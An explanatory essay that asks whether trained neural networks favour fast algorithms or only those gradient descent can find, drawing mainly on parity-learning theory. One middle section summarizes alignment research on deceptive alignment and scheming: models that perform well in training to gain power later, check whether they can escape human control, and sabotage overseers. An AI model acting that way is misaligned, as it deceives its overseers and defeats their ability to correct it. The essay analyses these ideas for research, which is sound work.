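# Do neural networks prefer fast algorithms, or only the ones gradient descent can find?

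## Two explanations for the same preference

A neural network is a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what it computes. Training by gradient descent measures the network's error on examples (the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times, without anyone specifying the algorithm. When researchers examine trained networks, they often find shallow solutions, with many small computations running in parallel, to problems that have an obvious step-by-step solution. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, often show this pattern. Some writers on AI safety explain it as a preference for fast algorithms, and they base arguments on that preference about which goals and kinds of reasoning training will produce. Another explanation is that gradient descent has trouble finding long sequential algorithms, and the apparent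 preference for speed is a by-product.

A small example is 8-bit parity, the task of telling whether a string such as 10110010 contains an odd or an even number of 1s. One method starts at "even", reads the bits from left to right, and switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This takes 8 steps, each of which has to wait for the previous one. The other method adds up all the bits at once, gets 4, and reads off that 4 is even. A network can do this with a single hidden layer of eight units. Every unit receives the sum *s* of all the bits, and unit *k* outputs 1 when *s* is at least *k* and 0 otherwise. The network's answer is unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3, and so on to minus unit 8. With *s* = 4, the first four units are on, and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 gives 0, for even. With *s* = 5, the result is 1, for odd. Longer strings require more units, but the network still takes only two steps, one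 for the hidden layer and one for the output.

The serial depth of an algorithm is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another, so the tally has serial depth 8 and the counter has serial depth 2. The counter is a computational shortcut, which is a correct solution whose serial depth grows more slowly than the number of steps in the obvious sequential algorithm. Expressivity is about whether some setting of a network's weights computes a given function. Learnability is stricter, because it requires gradient descent to reach a given solution from ordinary starting weights with a feasible amount of data and number of training steps. A speed preference is a tendency of training to select, among solutions that fit the data equally well, those that need less computation to run.

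"Less computation" can mean fewer total operations or fewer sequential steps (lower serial depth). For *n* bits, the counter as wired here needs about *n*² multiplications, while the tally needs *n* flips. At 100 bits, that is roughly 10,000 multiplications versus 100 flips. The counter is fast only because it works in parallel, so a preference for little total work could favour the tally. The shortcuts that transformers learn reduce serial depth, so that is mostly the kind of speed at issue here.

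### What could reward speed?

Training an ordinary network doesn't directly reward speed. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the weights are. If a 24-layer network has the parity answer after layer 2, the other 22 layers still run, even if they only carry the answer to the output. The loss measures how wrong the output is and has no term for runtime, so it doesn't favor a solution that needs 2 layers over an equally accurate one that needs 8. Any preference for speed must therefore have an indirect cause.

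Some participants in online debates about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) conclude that speed is not a selection pressure at all. They think the pressure comes from regularization, which is anything in training that favours some well-fitting weights over others, such as a penalty on large weights. Regularization acts much more like a preference for low complexity than for speed. But a circuit that depends on fewer parameters will often finish sooner too, so a pressure to use fewer parameters would produce fast algorithms as a side effect. The network's size does rule out algorithms that need more layers than the network has. This limit would matter a great deal if good weight settings were rare and barely fit in the network, but in present-day networks they seem to be plentiful, and training can move smoothly from one trade-off to another.

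A related complaint is that theorists usually define a preference for short or fast programs over programs of every length and runtime, whereas training searches the weights of a single circuit after its designers have fixed its structure, size and runtime. A theorem about programs of all lengths therefore needs a separate argument before it applies to a network. But one can still compare the speed of algorithms that fit inside the fixed circuit, because some finish earlier than others.

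The strongest answer to the denial starts from the fixed budget. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum essay from 2022, describes deep learning as tuning a massively parallel computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation used for one thing is then unavailable for anything else. The essay argues against the idea that networks will learn to search, that is, to evaluate many candidate answers before returning the best. Search is attractive if one wants the shortest program, but a short program can be extremely slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be sorted, is probably about the shortest sorting program, and it is far too slow to be practical. A network limited to 50 steps will usually do better with a collection of direct heuristics.

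Suppose a 24-layer network needs the parity of 8 bits as one small step in predicting text. A tally that uses one layer per flip takes 8 layers and leaves 16 for whatever uses the result, while counting takes 2 and leaves 22. If the extra 6 layers lower the loss, gradient descent can favour counting even though the loss has no runtime term.

This mechanism is real, but it applies only when depth is scarce and later work has to wait for the answer, since unrelated computations can run beside the tally in the same layers. In a network with layers to spare, the pressure should fade. The essay allows for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where no algorithm is faster than search and compactness might determine which algorithm the network learns. In the discussion beneath it, its author also grants that gradient descent holds time and space fixed and selects for weights of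 small norm (roughly, small overall size). The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that good general-purpose search enumerates few candidates and relies on heuristics that carry over from problem to problem, so it would take less computation than the essay supposes.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose researchers examine the inside of a trained network and find that it counts. It may count because counting is fast to run and something in training favored less serial depth.

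The network may also count because counting is easy to find. A tally that skips even one of the 8 bits is right on exactly half of all strings, the same as guessing, so a nearly finished tally doesn't reduce the error and gradient descent has no improvement to follow. Once a network adds up all its inputs, partial learning does reduce the error. If it has learned the correct answer for only the three most common sums (3, 4 and 5), it is already right on at least 71% of strings. Getting all the bits into the sum is still the hard part, and theorists have proved that parity in general is hard for gradient descent.

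Or nothing else fits. A 4-layer network has no room to flip a tally eight times in a row, whatever its weights.

The remaining possibility is that counting is simple in some general sense unrelated to runtime. This explanation needs a stated measure of simplicity. The tally and the counter compute the same function on 8-bit strings, so a bias toward simple functions cannot favor either one there. A simplicity bias can distinguish them only if it applies to the weights or if the two algorithms differ outside the training data, which they do. Given a string with nine 1s, the tally outputs "odd", while the counter runs out of units and outputs "even". One candidate measure is solution volume, the share of randomly drawn weight settings that compute a given function.

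More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different results when the training set-up changes. In the table, "tally" stands for any sequential solution and "counting" for any parallel one.

| Why the network counts | Allow more layers | Train on the intermediate steps too | Start from a working tally | Change the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting is cheap to run | Counting persists, less firmly once layers are plentiful | The tally appears, then gives way to counting when the step signals stop | Training drifts toward counting | Little change |
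| Counting is easy to find | Little change: the tally now fits but stays out of reach | The tally becomes learnable and stays | The tally stays | The outcome may change, most of all with a method that does not follow gradients |
| Only counting fits | The tally can appear once there is a layer for every step | No change at fixed depth | Impossible: no such weights exist | No change |
| Counting is simple in a general sense | Change only if the new layers alter which solution is simplest | The simplest solution that also matches the steps wins | Drift only if a simpler solution fits and some pressure, such as a weight penalty, acts | Little change if the bias comes from the architecture, more if it comes from the optimizer |

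Adding layers is a poor test on its own. It makes room for the tally but can also make the network harder to train, so if a deep network still counts, the reason could equally be that counting is fast or that it is easy to find. A better test is to put a working tally into the starting weights by hand, which removes the problem of finding it, and then train on answers alone. If training replaces the tally with counting, the difficulty of finding the tally cannot be the reason. If the tally survives, the result is harder to interpret, because gradient descent barely changes the weights once the loss is near zero, so a weak preference for speed would not show. The experiment therefore needs some pressure that keeps the weights moving, such as a second task that competes for the same layers. A weight penalty would also keep them moving, but the resulting drift could reflect a preference for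 simplicity as easily as for speed.

### Speed as an argument against deception

The phrase "speed prior" predates these disputes. A prior is a set of probabilities that a learner assigns before it sees any data. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, the standard ideal in the theory of prediction, gives every program that could have produced the data a weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is the program's length in bits, regardless of how long it takes to run. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed counting time as well. In a simple version, a program that runs for *t* steps gets the weight 2^(−*l*)/*t*, so doubling the runtime lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that the prior was a way to translate limited resources into prior probabilities, and applied it to physics on the assumption that a finite program computes the whole history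 of the universe.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) define a speed prior more generally as a probability distribution that puts low probability on strings that no program computes efficiently. They prove that their own variant can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, though their variant takes doubly exponential time to compute. These results concern ideal predictors and give no reason to think that gradient descent behaves like one.

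*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, connects this question to AI safety. It calls the training process the base optimizer. A trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used to score it in training. The worry most relevant here appears in *Deceptive Alignment*, which is part of the same work. A mesa-optimizer may come to model the training objective and learn that training will modify it if it scores poorly. It then has a reason to behave well during training, whatever its own objective is.

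*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) traces how speed entered the discussion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued that a strong enough preference for simple programs can produce deceptive models, and had left open whether a penalty on running time would do the same. The argument about simplicity is that many powerful optimizers with very simple objectives are short, so the simplest program that solves a complex enough task is probably one of them. Many such optimizers would benefit from being selected, so they would perform well in training, but few simple objectives are the ones people want. However, a deceptive program has to spend time working out whether it is still in training, and an honest program does not. The hope was that a heavy enough penalty on running time would therefore select the honest program.

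*Musings on the Speed Prior* quotes a similar hope from a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A model might answer questions by looking up its own beliefs or by simulating what a human would say. Simulation seems to take much more work, because answering even one question requires inference through a whole model of a person's beliefs. The report presents penalizing computation time as more promising than its earlier proposals.

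Hubinger disputed the general claim in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, taking "fastest program" to mean the smallest circuit that solves a task. For some tasks, such as classifying a new image given a fresh set of labelled examples, the fastest general method is plausibly to learn, by searching for a good model and then running it. If many such tasks are combined into one, the minimal circuit for the combination contains a learning algorithm. But the penalty on time applies to the search and not to the model it finds, so the fastest search need not return the fastest model. If the search returns a deceptive model on even one of the tasks, the minimal circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

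Commenters objected that learning is what people do when they cannot write the answer down, and that a lookup table would be faster still. Hubinger replies that a circuit has to contain every entry of the table, so the computation the table requires grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm uses a constant amount on each. Christiano, commenting on Carauleanu's post, broadly agreed with the commenters for machines that can store a large table and read only the part they need. Circuits cannot do that, so "fastest" means something different for them. An ordinary forward pass resembles a circuit, since all of it runs on every input. Carauleanu suggests that if the loss penalizes the runtime of the whole network, gradient descent can reshape the inner learner too, and the penalty might carry over after all. Hubinger concludes that a time penalty cannot be the entire solution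 but might be part of one.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives the most careful account of how much extra computation deception would take. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later. Such a model has to work out that good performance serves its long-run goal, and it has to check, often and accurately, whether it can escape human control yet, while humans set traps for it. If it also sabotages its overseers in the meantime, it has to keep its cover stories consistent. Carlsmith expects the decision to play along to take fairly little computation, the checking to take more, and the sabotage to take the most.

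Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and that a schemer takes at least ten steps to decide to play along, during which it does nothing else useful. Those steps use about 0.1% of the available computation. In return, a schemer can have a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth (0.0001%) of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, and sees no reason to expect that saving to outweigh the lost computation. The loss would be smaller if the scheming ran in parallel with useful work, or if the model stored its conclusion and reused it.

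Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways speed could matter. Extra reasoning may lower reward by taking computation away from the task, or gradient descent may favour speed independently of reward. The argument from a fixed budget supports only the first, and its force depends on how strongly training pushes the network to save computation. Carlsmith concedes that differences of 0.1% could be lost in the noise from other factors, such as when training stops. A limit on depth restricts computation on the hardest inputs but leaves spare layers on easy ones. To disfavour scheming on easy inputs, training would have to penalize average computation.

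In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger doubted that developers could strengthen the penalty on purpose. According to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, he accepted that deceptive models are slower but thought a bias toward less computation would reduce performance too much. Carlsmith reports a further reason for pessimism: developers keep building larger networks, which offer more computation and so let simpler and slower algorithms run to completion. Hubinger adds that the smallest network that fits its training data tends to generalize worst, as shown in plots of test error against network size. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that current models do not fit all their training data, so it is unclear whether the comparison applies to them.

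If trained networks come out shallow, strategies that need long chains of reasoning are at a disadvantage. Whether the cause is runtime or difficulty of discovery hardly matters while the training method stays fixed, but it matters when developers change the method, because some changes affect only one cause. For example, training signals on intermediate steps make long algorithms easier to find. If networks lacked long reasoning because it was hard to find, they will now learn it, including scheming, and nothing will remove it, whereas a true speed preference would still work against it. Similarly, letting a model write out intermediate steps as text lifts a limit on serial depth.

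Which quantity to estimate also depends on which explanation is correct. Carlsmith's 0.1% figure matters if training is sensitive to computation. If learnability is the constraint, the length of the schemer's reasoning matters less than whether each piece of it lowers the loss, or whether the model has already learned that kind of reasoning from human text.

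## Why gradient descent fails to learn parity

Parity is the best-understood case of a solution whose parts do not lower the loss on their own. The counter described earlier computes parity in two serial steps, so a general preference for fast algorithms should favour the counter. Yet networks trained on moderately long strings usually do no better than chance.

In the general version of the task, each input has *d* bits, and the answer is the parity of a hidden subset *S* of *k* bits. The learner sees random strings with their answers and has to work out which bits are in *S*. The 8-bit example was full parity, where *S* contains every bit. If we write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the answer is the product of the bits in *S*, which is +1 for even parity and −1 for odd.

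### How little the gradient reveals

For the candidate subsets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the product of the two parities is *x*₁*x*₂ · *x*₁*x*₃ = *x*₂*x*₃, since *x*₁² is always 1. If all strings are equally likely, *x*₂*x*₃ is +1 and −1 equally often, so it averages 0. The same is true of any two different subsets, because the bits they share cancel and at least one other bit remains, which is as likely to be −1 as +1. Two different parities therefore agree on exactly half of all strings, which makes them uncorrelated, or orthogonal. This is why the unfinished tally did no better than guessing. Since *d* bits have 2^*d* subsets, there are 2^*d* mutually orthogonal targets.

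Gradient descent follows gradients instead of guessing subsets, so we need to work out how much a gradient depends on *S*. Suppose the network outputs *f*(*x*), the correct answer is *y*, and the loss is ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². The gradient for one weight is the average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)·*g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the part containing *y* depends on the target, so the gradient depends on *S* only through the correlation between *g* and the correct parity. The 2^*d* possible parities are orthogonal, so by a many-dimensional version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their correlations with *g* add up to the average of *g*². For a randomly chosen target, the average squared correlation is therefore the average of *g*² divided by 2^*d*.

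*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) shows that the gradient's variance across possible targets is at most *G*²/2^*d*, where *G*² is an upper limit on the average of *g*² summed over all the weights. For 30 bits, the choice of target typically shifts the gradient by no more than *G*/2¹⁵, or 0.003% of *G*. Estimating a gradient from *m* random examples produces an error of around *G*/√*m*, so detecting that shift in one step takes about 2³⁰ (a billion) examples, as many as there are 30-bit strings. The derivation does not depend on the network's architecture, so extra layers or units do not help.

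Their experiment fits the bound. They trained a network on randomly chosen parities of *d* bits. It had one hidden layer of 10*d* units, which is easily enough to compute any such parity. Learning slowed as *d* grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

An older theorem, proved by Michael Kearns in 1998, covers a wider class of learners, those that never see individual examples. They can ask for the average of any function of the input and answer, which they receive with a small error. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, because each step uses an average of gradients. Kearns's theorem, called the statistical query bound, is that any such learner needs a number of queries exponential in *d* to learn some parity. For subsets of known size *k*, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives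 a bound on the order of *d*^*k* queries with a constant level of noise. Only about *k* log *d* examples are needed to identify the subset in principle.

So the data contain the answer, and a learner that can use examples one at a time can find it with school algebra. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if bit *i* belongs to *S* and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose 110 and 011 are odd and 111 is even. Then *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1, *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1, and *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0. Adding the first and last equations gives *s*₃ = 1. The second equation then gives *s*₂ = 0, and the first gives *s*₁ = 1, so *S* is {1, 3}. Gaussian elimination generalizes this procedure and needs only about *d* examples.

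For 30 bits, elimination needs a few dozen examples instead of a billion. Gradient descent loses this advantage because averaging many examples into one number obscures the equation each example provides. Elimination is also fragile, because a few wrong answers make the equations contradict each other. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe parity with such errors, called noisy parity, is hard for every algorithm, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief.

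### Hardness for one particular parity

These bounds show that every method fails on some parity, but which one may depend on the method, so they don't show that full parity is hard. If the class contains only one function, a statistical query learner can output that function without making any queries. Also, in Kearns's theorem an adversary can choose the errors in the answers, whereas the noise in ordinary gradients is random.

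Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera closed part of the gap in 2022 with an argument from symmetry. Ordinary random starting weights treat all input positions alike, so a network that fails to learn the parity of a typical subset of 15 out of 30 bits will fail on any particular one. There are about 155 million subsets of that size but only one of size 30, so the argument doesn't show that full parity is hard to learn.

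*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that any fixed parity of sufficient size is hard to learn in one standard set-up. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, or 0 if that is negative. The starting weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each step follows the exact gradient and adds normal noise with the same standard deviation. The loss is minus the correlation between the network's output and the correct answer, so a perfect network has a loss of −1 and one that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.

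Such a network can compute the parity of *k* bits by counting, with *k* + 1 hidden units. The theorem concerns whether training finds a network that does so. It requires *d* to be at least 30, and *k* to be at least 72 times the larger of ln(6*Nd*σ) and ln(5*Nd*σ²(*T* + 1)), where *N* is the number of hidden units and *T* the number of steps. Under those conditions, the correlation after *T* steps is below e^(−*k*/18) in absolute value, except with probability at most (η√*T*/2σ + *T* + 2)·e^(−*k*/18), where η is the step size.

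The proof relies on a hidden unit's gradient, which depends on how well the target correlates with whether the unit's weighted sum is positive. If all the weights are equal, the sign of the sum is a majority vote, and its correlation with the parity of 100 bits can be a few hundredths. Shoshani and Shamir prove that with random weights, the squared correlation averages less than 6e^(−*k*/4), which makes a typical correlation smaller than 0.00001 for 100 bits. Weight settings with a useful gradient exist, but they are rare. At nearly all other settings, the added noise swamps the gradient, so the weights move at random and are very unlikely to reach one of the rare settings.

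Suppose there are 10,000 bits and 1,000 hidden units, with σ = 1 and a million steps. The larger logarithm is ln(5 × 10¹³), about 31.5, so the theorem applies only if *k* is at least about 2,270. At that size, the correlation after a million steps is below 10⁻⁵⁴. The theorem doesn't cover a parity of 2,000 bits in the same network.

The theorem's constants are too large for it to predict what happens on small problems. Even for a network that is only just wide enough, with σ and *T* as before, it first applies to full parity at around 2,220 bits, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that training failed near 30. The value σ = 1 is also unrealistic, because noise of that size, added a million times, would by itself move each weight about 1,000 away from zero. Lowering σ to 0.01 in the 10,000-bit example reduces the threshold only to about 1,610. The factor of 72 is probably a product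 of the proof, and the experiments suggest that difficulty begins far earlier. The theorem does show that gradient descent can fail to learn a fixed, known, easily expressed function, even without an adversary or a hidden subset. Its proof does not extend to the squared loss, except for a network of one unit, or to stochastic gradient descent, the method people actually use, which estimates each gradient from a few examples.

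Whether gradient descent learns parity also depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn full parity in a polynomial number of steps if its first-layer weights start at +1 or −1 at random. With normally distributed weights instead and everything else unchanged, noisy gradient descent needs exponential time. With ±1 weights, every hidden unit already adds up all the bits with equal weight, apart from some flipped signs, and flipping a sign only swaps even and odd. The first layer of a network that counts bits is therefore in place before training begins, and gradient descent only has to set the output weights. In one version of the result, a single step is enough. Learning still succeeds if the starting weights are randomly perturbed by about 1/*d*, but the theory predicts failure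 once the perturbation is a large enough constant.

This comparison separates speed from learnability. Both networks have the same architecture and the same available solutions, and each solution takes the same compute to run in either network. The networks differ only in their starting point, which determines whether training succeeds.

### Parities of a few bits

When *k* is small, training for *d*^*k* steps is feasible. For example, there are only 230,300 ways to choose 4 bits out of 50. Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with between 1 and 1,024 examples per step. In every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. A simplified transformer also succeeded when it had at least 16 examples per step. The number of steps grew as *d*^O(*k*), meaning *d* raised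 to some constant multiple of *k*, which is close to the statistical query limit.

The training curves stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues found that this drop was not a lucky hit from blind search. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no run did in a million trials. Runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when trained on different examples, so the starting weights mattered more than luck during training.

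Their explanation is a small imbalance in the gradient. Consider a single unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient on the weight of bit *i* is a correlation between a majority vote and the target parity multiplied by bit *i*. That product is a parity of *k* − 1 bits if *i* is in *S*, because bit *i* cancels, and of *k* + 1 bits otherwise. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights receive slightly larger gradients. The difference is about *d*^(−(*k*−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly *d*^(*k*−1) examples. With 50 bits, that is on the order of 100,000 examples for *k* = 4 and 2 × 10¹⁵ for *k* = 10.

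Partly learning a parity doesn't improve accuracy, but the weights can still be moving in the right direction. Barak and colleagues tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw steady progress while the loss was flat. They proved that an idealized network shows the same pattern for parities of three or more bits, with an error of at least 49% for almost all the training time before it succeeds. A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. However, the benefit of this gradual progress shrinks quickly as *k* grows, and in their larger experiments the number of steps grew faster than the trend from the smaller ones.

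In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) asked what can make up for a shortage of examples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their version of the statistical query bound implies that, for at least one parity, the chance of learning anything is at most 2 × parameters × steps × examples, divided by the number of possible subsets. If 10 of 100 bits are relevant, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets, so a network with 10,000 parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, has at most about a 1.2% chance. Using ten times as many parameters or ten times as many examples raises that limit to 12%. The bound assumes worst-case noise, so real runs may do better.

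Width helps because each hidden unit is another chance to find the relevant bits. In the version that Edelman and colleagues analyse, every unit starts out connected to a few random bits. A unit that happens to include all the relevant ones needs far fewer examples to single them out, and a wider network is more likely to contain such a unit. This matched the results of about 200,000 training runs, with 10 to 100,000 hidden units, in which wider networks succeeded more often, from less data and in fewer steps. Width makes features easier to find whether or not anything rewards a short runtime, so the learnability explanation has its own mechanism for producing parallel solutions. The experiments had no deeper sequential solution competing with the wide one, so they can't show how much width matters when both are possible.

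### Sharp minima in transformers

Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, adds another difficulty because it takes weighted averages. A one-layer transformer can compute parity at a given length by averaging all the bits and passing the result to a row of counting units like those in the 8-bit network. With 100 bits, fifty 1s give an average of 0.50 and fifty-one give 0.51, and the answer has to change between the two. With 1,000 bits, the difference is only 0.001. The network has to magnify these tiny differences, so a slight error in a weight can make the answer wrong.

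Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this into a general theorem. They use average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings. For strings of *d* bits, it is *d* for full parity, about √*d* for majority, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. The theorem concerns the average squared change in a transformer's output when one shifts all its weights a tiny distance in a random direction. If average sensitivity grows in proportion to *d*, this change doesn't shrink to zero as the shift does, provided the strings are long enough. For parity with outputs of ±1, its limit is at least 1 in a wide network. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated, sharp minima, and almost any small step away from one ruins it.

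In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed, so these results describe only the solutions that training reached. The theorem covers only very long strings and transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It describes the loss surface but not the path that gradient descent takes across it.

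David Chiang and Peter Cholak had earlier found the same fragility in a transformer they built by hand to compute parity (*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, 2022). Its accuracy was extremely sensitive to the parameter that computes the fraction of 1s. Transformers with the same number of layers and heads did not learn parity when trained from scratch.

Sharpness does not fully separate the learnability explanation from the simplicity explanation. Hahn and Rofin's proof implies that highly sensitive functions occupy a tiny share of weight space, so a bias toward functions that occupy more of it would also predict failure on parity. Neither explanation depends on runtime. Majority and parity can both be computed by averaging the bits and then applying a layer of units, but transformers learn only majority easily.

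### When parity becomes learnable

Much of the difficulty comes from uniform inputs, and biased inputs can remove it. Suppose each bit is a 1 only 5% of the time, so it averages 0.9 in the ±1 notation, and *k* = 20. The covariance between the answer and a relevant bit is then 0.9¹⁹ − 0.9²¹, or about 0.026, while for an irrelevant bit it is exactly 0. Ten thousand examples are enough to distinguish relevant bits from irrelevant ones by testing each bit separately. With uniform inputs, both covariances are 0. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have such helpful structure. Text is far from uniform, so language models should fail in the same way only on parts of a task that lack such partial clues.

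Gradient descent can also learn parity with an unusual network. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) constructs a network and starting weights with which gradient descent, given one example per step, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. That includes Gaussian elimination, which learns parities. The construction does not depend on which parity is correct, and it tolerates some noise. The same guarantee is impossible for noisy gradient descent that averages over large enough batches, whatever the network and starting weights. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore too strong without a description of the network, its starting weights, the batch size and the data.

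A more practical solution is to train on the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers can learn parity this way when they write the steps out.

### A fast solution that training misses

A one-layer transformer can compute parity for strings of a fixed length, but it must grow with that length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that when attention does the computation, *k* attention heads, which are separate averaging operations within the layer, can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1. In *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026), Hsu allows a more complicated formula to combine the heads and shows that the number of heads times the degree of that formula must still be at least a quarter of the number of bits. Kozachinskiy,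 Steifer and Wałęga prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that no fixed one-layer transformer computes parity at every length, and they construct a four-layer one that does.

These solutions are about as fast as a transformer's solution can be, but ordinary training tends to miss them as strings get longer, so low runtime is not enough for training to select an algorithm. Training can fail on short strings too. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), four-layer transformers could not fit even their training data on 8-bit parity.

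These results don't rule out a preference for fast algorithms where gradient descent can reach several solutions, but on long parities it usually reaches none. They also don't show that sequential algorithms are harder to find than parallel ones. The variance bound applies to the target function, whatever the network, so when the subset is hidden, it hinders finding the parallel tally as much as the sequential counter.

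For full parity, the slower algorithm can even be easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin point out that recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a stored state, easily fit parity and generalize correctly to longer strings. Like the tally, they take one serial step per bit, but the same small update applies at every position, so the network only has to learn it once.

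## When gradient descent can learn multi-step computations

A recurrent network that tallies bits has only one small update to learn. But if it trains on answers alone, it gets feedback only at the end of the string, and gradient descent has to trace that feedback back through every step. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed this problem in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (1994). The effect of an early state on the final error is a product with one factor per step. If every factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the effect to about 0.00003 of its original size, and the gradient carries almost no information about the early steps. If every factor is 1.1, the effect grows nearly 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients.

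Recurrent networks can represent long dependencies, but gradient descent has trouble learning them. This is hard to avoid, because a network that holds one bit for a long time despite noise has to damp small disturbances to its state. The gradient measures the effect of these disturbances, so it vanishes when the network stores the bit reliably. Trained networks could therefore lack long sequential computations even if nothing in training favoured fast algorithms.

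Transformers reduce the problem because each layer adds its result to its input, which gives the gradient a more direct path to earlier layers. But the bounds on parity depend on the target function, so they hold no matter how well gradients pass through the network. Researchers therefore later studied which multi-step targets gradient descent can learn.

### Deep solutions that begin as shallow ones

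One answer is that a shallow network must already do better than chance on the task. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this with the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for *n* rounds. The network has to tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this by folding the line once per round so that the pieces lie on top of each other. For 50 rounds, 101 layers of 10 units are enough, while the width a shallow network needs grows exponentially with *n*.

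Whether training finds the folding solution depends on which gaps the examples come from. A shallow network can beat chance by rejecting the large gaps if many examples come from them, but it can barely do so if all of them come from the smallest gaps. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in this second case, a deep network's gradient is usually exactly zero at the start of training. For 50 rounds and a network of 101 layers with 100 units each, the probability is at least 95%. The random starting network bends the line at too few places to separate the tiny pieces from the tiny gaps, so the two kinds of example cancel out in the gradient.

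In their experiments on a two-dimensional version, five-layer networks came close to zero error when the examples covered all the gap sizes, and did much worse when the examples were concentrated on the smallest gaps. But on another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, wide enough networks did equally well either way.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient descent on deep networks fails in general when shallow networks perform close to chance on the target. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021). Under technical assumptions, gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target only if some three-layer network, possibly a very wide one, does at least slightly better than chance on it. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed.

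If deep solutions have to grow out of shallow ones, training will produce many shallow solutions whether or not it rewards speed. But training doesn't always find a shortcut when a deep solution is hard to find. In the smallest-gap case, no small shallow solution exists, and training fails.

### Staircases of partial results

A computation can also be easy to learn because its partial results show up in the answer. Suppose each input has 100 bits, written as +1 or −1. The target *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ includes the partial results *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂ as terms. Without those terms, the target is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, a three-bit parity, and a learner that relies on correlations has to find the right triple among 161,700.

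A network can learn the longer target one bit at a time. Multiplying the target by *x*₁ gives 1 + *x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃, which averages 1, while multiplying it by any other bit gives an average of 0, so the network can identify *x*₁ first. It can then find *x*₂ by looking at products that include *x*₁. The target times *x*₁*x*₂ is *x*₂ + 1 + *x*₃, which again averages 1, while *x*₁ times any other bit has no correlation with the target. The network can find the third bit in the same way. A learner that adds one bit at a time has to consider 100 single bits, 99 pairs and 98 triples, or 297 candidates.

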